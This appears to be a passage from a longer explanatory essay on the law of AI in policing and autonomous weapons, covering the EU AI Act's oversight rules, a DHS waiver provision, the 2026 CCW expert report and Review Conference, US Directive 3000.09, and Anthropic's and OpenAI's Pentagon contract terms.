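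On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that would have let police use remotely controlled robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. Only senior commanders could have authorised this. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to robots but might use one to carry explosives. After public protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December and prohibited lethal use while a committee reconsidered the policy.

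Supporters of armed police robots argue that they keep officers out of danger. But an officer who is safe can also wait, which weakens the case for killing a suspect who is trapped and threatening nobody within reach. Opponents fear that police will kill more readily when doing so carries no risk for them. Neither argument depends on automation. If police let software choose whom a robot attacks, they would add the risk that it wrongly labels someone a threat.

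### The European Union's rules

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has barred police from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It also bars them from using live face recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit each such use, and a court or independent authority must approve it. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the face recognition system's output.

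Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law may waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The exception therefore covers many of the officials who can detain someone because of a match.

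This article was due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes police and border work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lie detectors for border guards, such as iBorderCtrl, are on the list of sensitive uses. A camera system that detects only guns does not clearly fit any of the list's categories.

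Even if Article 14 had covered the Kenwood system, it might not have prevented what happened. Staff understood the alert, rejected it and reversed it, which is what the article is supposed to make possible. The article's requirements concern people's power over the AI system, but the failure at Kenwood occurred in the steps between that system and the police.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the army's gate gun. If the police used the same camera and software to decide whom to stop, the exclusion would no longer apply, but the duties under the Act would still depend on whether that use counted as high-risk.

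Article 11 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police use of personal data, requires EU states to prohibit decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. States may allow exceptions by law if they provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric data, need further safeguards, and states must prohibit profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data.

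The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could avoid it by having an officer approve every match, however briefly. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar loophole in general data-protection law. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to matches that officers routinely follow, but the judgment did not concern the police directive.

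EU law is stricter about airline passenger data, which police and border agencies search to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must individually review every automated match. In 2022 the Court of Justice noted that such reviews had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong in 2018 and 2019. The reviewers were doing more than approving the software's output, although the figure does not show how many wrong matches they missed.

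### Homeland Security's waiver

The US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the country's border and immigration agencies, revised its Directive 139-08 in September 2026. The directive bars those agencies from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of government benefits. MeriTalk reports that the revision kept this ban but changed when human oversight is mandatory. The previous version, from January 2025, required oversight for AI that affected safety or rights, or that the department used for significant or final decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects.

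If officers may not arrest someone on a face-recognition match alone, how much this protects people depends on what else counts as a basis for an arrest. In 2025 the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had called a match in their face-recognition app "definitive" and said an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. An officer who did so would in effect be relying on the app alone, even if the arrest report listed other grounds.

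The revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must consult relevant officials and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override the law, federal regulations or government-wide policy.

In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that a waiver under the policy needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. He said that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

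DHS does not appear to have answered this objection publicly, so its position has to be inferred from the directive, which presents waivers as documented exceptions within the law. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency would check any AI used under a new $125 million monitoring contract for compliance with the directive, but did not address the waiver.

The critics' point is strong, though a waiver would not remove every protection, because the Constitution would still require probable cause for an arrest. But the Constitution does not expressly forbid officers to base probable cause on a software match, so the directive's ban adds a safeguard that a court might not. The chief AI officer can now waive that ban without telling the people who might be arrested. Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop reports that the officer has done so, but the directive requires no public notice, so outsiders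 might not find out.

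## Rules for autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law applies to them as it does to other weapons, so an officer who switches on an automated gun guarding a gate must already observe distinction, proportionality and precautions. Governments disagree about whether these duties are enough or whether new rules should specify which autonomous weapons an army may use. They have debated this mainly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

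### How the weapons convention works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, aims to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Treaty supporters want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

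The parties decide by consensus. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, this lets any single country block an agreement, and deals tend to be weak enough for every country to accept. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners accuse some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. The main argument for requiring consensus is that a treaty without the countries that build these weapons would leave most of the weapons unregulated.

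States have ways around a blocked consensus, but none is easy. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested in September 2026 that states explore this. The conference would probably still need consensus to adopt anything. States could also negotiate outside the convention's forum, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions.

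### The expert group's report of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings to draft "elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026.

The report describes autonomous weapons by what they can do, as the December 2025 draft did. The draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person had set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations machine transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said before the report's adoption that he understood the paragraph to cover systems based on their capabilities, whatever their designers intended.

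He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears in a sentence that seems to exclude some weapons from the description. The phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon still fits the description.

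On this reading, as under the American definition, a gun that fires on any vehicle travelling faster than 60 kilometres an hour is an autonomous weapon. If it has an unattended setting, it would apparently be one even on nights when a guard approves every shot. Manufacturers would therefore find it harder to escape the rules by advertising a weapon with an operator. The reading does not settle the case of the drone swarm whose target formation has scattered.

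### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment", and the group adopted that order. "Human" now describes only the judgement, so something other than a person might supply the control.

The debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations understood this. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that legal compliance may require. On that view, a lock that stops the gate gun after one burst is a control measure, and an officer's decision to fit it is the human judgement. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new because the text makes clear elsewhere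 that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), for "human" to go with both words.

A more practical disagreement was about when people must be able to act. Ireland proposed that they should be able to act on their judgement the whole time the system is operating. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Ireland's wording would have barred an officer from leaving the gate gun running and going indoors. As Italy described it a week later, the adopted text lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly", and indirect control could include limits set at dusk.

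The ICRC took a position between them. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. It considered the draft's practical measures, such as limits on area and duration, to be a minimum that every user must meet, though the details would vary from case to case. Canada denied that existing law required the measures or that users had to meet all of them together. An army that had limited the gun's hours but not its arc of fire would fall short under the ICRC's reading but might comply under Canada's.

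### What negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch lists the main losses in the adopted text and attributes them to pressure from several states, including Russia and the United States. The table compares the final report with the December draft.

| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
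| Body of law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL, or international law applicable in armed conflict (accounts differ) |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | Makers must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Making or stockpiling weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures | Paragraph removed |
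| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems | No such wording | No such wording, although drafts in 2026 had included it |

The chair said on 3 September that he had deleted former paragraph 34 because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have (session transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria regretted losing the paragraph's provisions on manufacturing.

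The loss of "design and development" matters for the gate gun because much of what happens to the driver depends on choices that engineers make years earlier, such as whether silence from the guard counts as permission to fire. The report keeps legal reviews, and a state can still review a weapon's legality before using it. But France listed the review of modified systems among the missing elements, along with limits on a system's power to change its own mission parameters. The report therefore gives little guidance on when an army that updates the gun's software every month has to review the gun again.

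Human Rights Watch says the text now refers only to IHL, but the chair summarised the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a somewhat broader phrase. Both versions leave out most situations in which police might use such a weapon.

Austria told a preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Austria and Human Rights Watch still regarded the report as a solid basis for negotiations. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control. A government that opposed any treaty could therefore join the consensus with governments that had wanted one for a decade.

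### What governments want

Russia argues most directly against new rules. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia agrees that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. A state could then count the officer's decision at dusk as human control.

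The United States has long objected to fixed formulas. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes US opposition to both "meaningful human control" and the "context-appropriate" phrase. In 2025 American delegates argued that the latter was a new term, not a requirement of IHL, and that states understood it differently (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). They preferred to spell out existing duties and the measures that help soldiers meet them. In September 2026 the United States called the new paragraphs on control and human judgement "critical advances" and asked for more time, smaller groups of specialists and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The following month it proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

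Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico are among the countries that want binding rules soon. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would combine it with political commitments. India stresses that countries face different security conditions and has asked for more time to deliberate. China supports further rules within the convention, but a French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* calls its position deliberately ambiguous because it favours a binding instrument only once conditions have matured.

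By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority of its members. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that called for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

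The vote shows that few governments openly oppose rules. However, the resolution is not binding, and some of the 163 may have very weak rules in mind. The five opponents would have lost under majority voting, but in Geneva one of them was enough to stop a decision.

### The Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 20 November for a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted a one-year deadline.

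The conference, which ran into the early hours of 21 November, gave an expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal nature. Anews reports that the instrument could be a binding protocol. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

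The mandate goes further than the previous one, because the experts now have to produce an instrument instead of elements for one, but it does not commit anyone to a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both the praise and the criticism are fair, because leaving the instrument's legal force open made agreement possible but also lets a state work on the text for two years and then refuse to be bound by it.

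### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had its own policy since 2012. Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

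The directive requires developers to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. For the gate gun, a proper test would include attackers who know the threshold and drive just below it. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Developers must test the weapon again after significant changes.

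Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and once before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

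One exemption from the senior review covers operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are materiel. The Phalanx clearly qualifies. The second version of the gate gun might too, since it defends a staffed base, a guard supervises it, and a speeding car gives little warning. The car is materiel, but it has a driver. If lawyers considered only the car, they could exempt the gun from senior review even though a mistake could kill a civilian.

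The directive also excludes mines, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, and cyber capabilities. Software that chose and disabled computers by itself would therefore need no approval under the directive, even if one of them ran a hospital's power supply. Other laws and Pentagon policies still apply to cyber operations.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. The deadline passed in September, but there is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon has issued the revision. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to American policy.

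The directive's phrase about human judgement is broad enough to cover very different practices, and much of the restraint on a weapon's designers comes from the reviews and tests. A revision could shorten the reviews or widen the exemptions without changing that phrase. The targeting manual approved in April suggests a move towards more automation, but it cannot grant an exemption from the directive.

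Congress could make part of the policy harder to change by writing it into law. A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite a directive in 90 days, but only Congress can amend a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill with rules on AI and autonomous weapons, including clauses on human judgement. The clauses will have no legal force unless both houses pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. Congress often doesn't finish the annual bill until December, and negotiators may drop or soften clauses before then.

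### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its technology under a contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

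The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a company dictating the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. A day later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful.

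Judging by their public statements, Anthropic and the Pentagon barely disagreed about what the military should do with Claude at that moment, but they did disagree about who decides. They may also have meant different things by human involvement. Anthropic refused to allow Claude in weapons that take people out of selecting and attacking targets altogether. An officer who switches on the gate gun and goes inside is involved in some sense, and the directive would allow that gun if senior officials approved it. "All lawful uses" could therefore include the use that the Pentagon said it did not want.

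The Pentagon has a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army cannot safely depend on a supplier that might withdraw its software during a war. Anthropic's answer is also strong. Manufacturers know how their products fail and ordinarily warn against unsafe uses, and refusing to sell for one purpose does not stop the government from buying elsewhere.

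The Pentagon reached an agreement with Anthropic's rival OpenAI within a day. Under the terms OpenAI published, the military may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause may prohibit little. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the policies in force at the time, even if they later changed. If so, the revision ordered in June should not loosen the clause. OpenAI also said it would run the models only on remote servers, not on the weapons themselves.

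That last condition is a technical control. Contract terms alone can't stop a customer from breaking them. Suppose the company that sold the gate camera forbids customers to connect it to a gun without a guard's approval. The army could change one setting, and the company might never learn of it, because the logs are secret. If the company finds out, it can sue or end the contract, but only after the driver has been killed. A company that runs the software on its own servers could see some uses and cut them off, but it could also disable the base's defence by mistake during an attack.

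The terms also cover only the supplier's product. Any competent programmer could write the gate gun's software without a language model, because it only has to compare a radar reading with the number 60. A ban on fully autonomous weapons also does not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve. The strike on the Minab school came the day after Trump's order, when the military was reportedly still using Claude inside Maven. Even if Claude had contributed to the targeting, Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons would not have prohibited that use, because people approved the strike.

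### Which wording would stop the gun?

Suppose the gate is in a war zone, civilians use the road, and the gun reacts only to speed. The table shows how the competing rules apply to the three versions of the gun, each built as a separate gun. "Allowed" means only that the rule's wording does not exclude that version. A particular shot may still break IHL.

| Wording | Guard must press to fire | Guard can stop the gun | Gun runs unattended |
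|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Allowed | Hard to justify | Very hard to justify |
| September 2026 report | Allowed | Depends on IHL | Depends on IHL |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps without senior review | Allowed after senior review |
| Russia's position | Allowed | For each state to decide | For each state to decide |
| ICRC's proposal | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
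| Stop Killer Robots' proposal | Allowed if the guard's control is meaningful | Forbidden unless the guard really can intervene | Forbidden |

The December draft would have prohibited a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also called on states to restrict autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The officer can set the perimeter by drawing a line on a map, but cannot know at dusk that every fast car will be a military object. Most of these provisions were worded as "should", so a determined government could have argued that it did not have to follow them.

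The September wording relies more on existing law. A government defending the unattended gun could quote the report and would say that the officer exercised judgement in choosing the hours and the speed, and indirect control through those choices. Its critics, who could quote the same report, would answer that nobody can judge an attack on a driver whom nobody has yet seen.

The ICRC's proposal is the clearest. Its limit on target types excludes the car, which rules out the second and third versions regardless of the guard's reaction time or the officer's intentions. The campaigners would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). The second version is hard to judge by their standard because the guard has a stop button but very little time to use it.

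None of the official texts excludes the first version, even if the guard presses the button every time the red frame appears. A gun that cannot fire until someone presses a button does not meet the description of an autonomous weapon, so the rules on control do not apply to it. The chair's reading in September narrows that gap for a gun with all three settings, because such a gun is always capable of firing alone. If an army removed the unattended setting, the gun would again fall outside the description, even if the guard still pressed the button every time.
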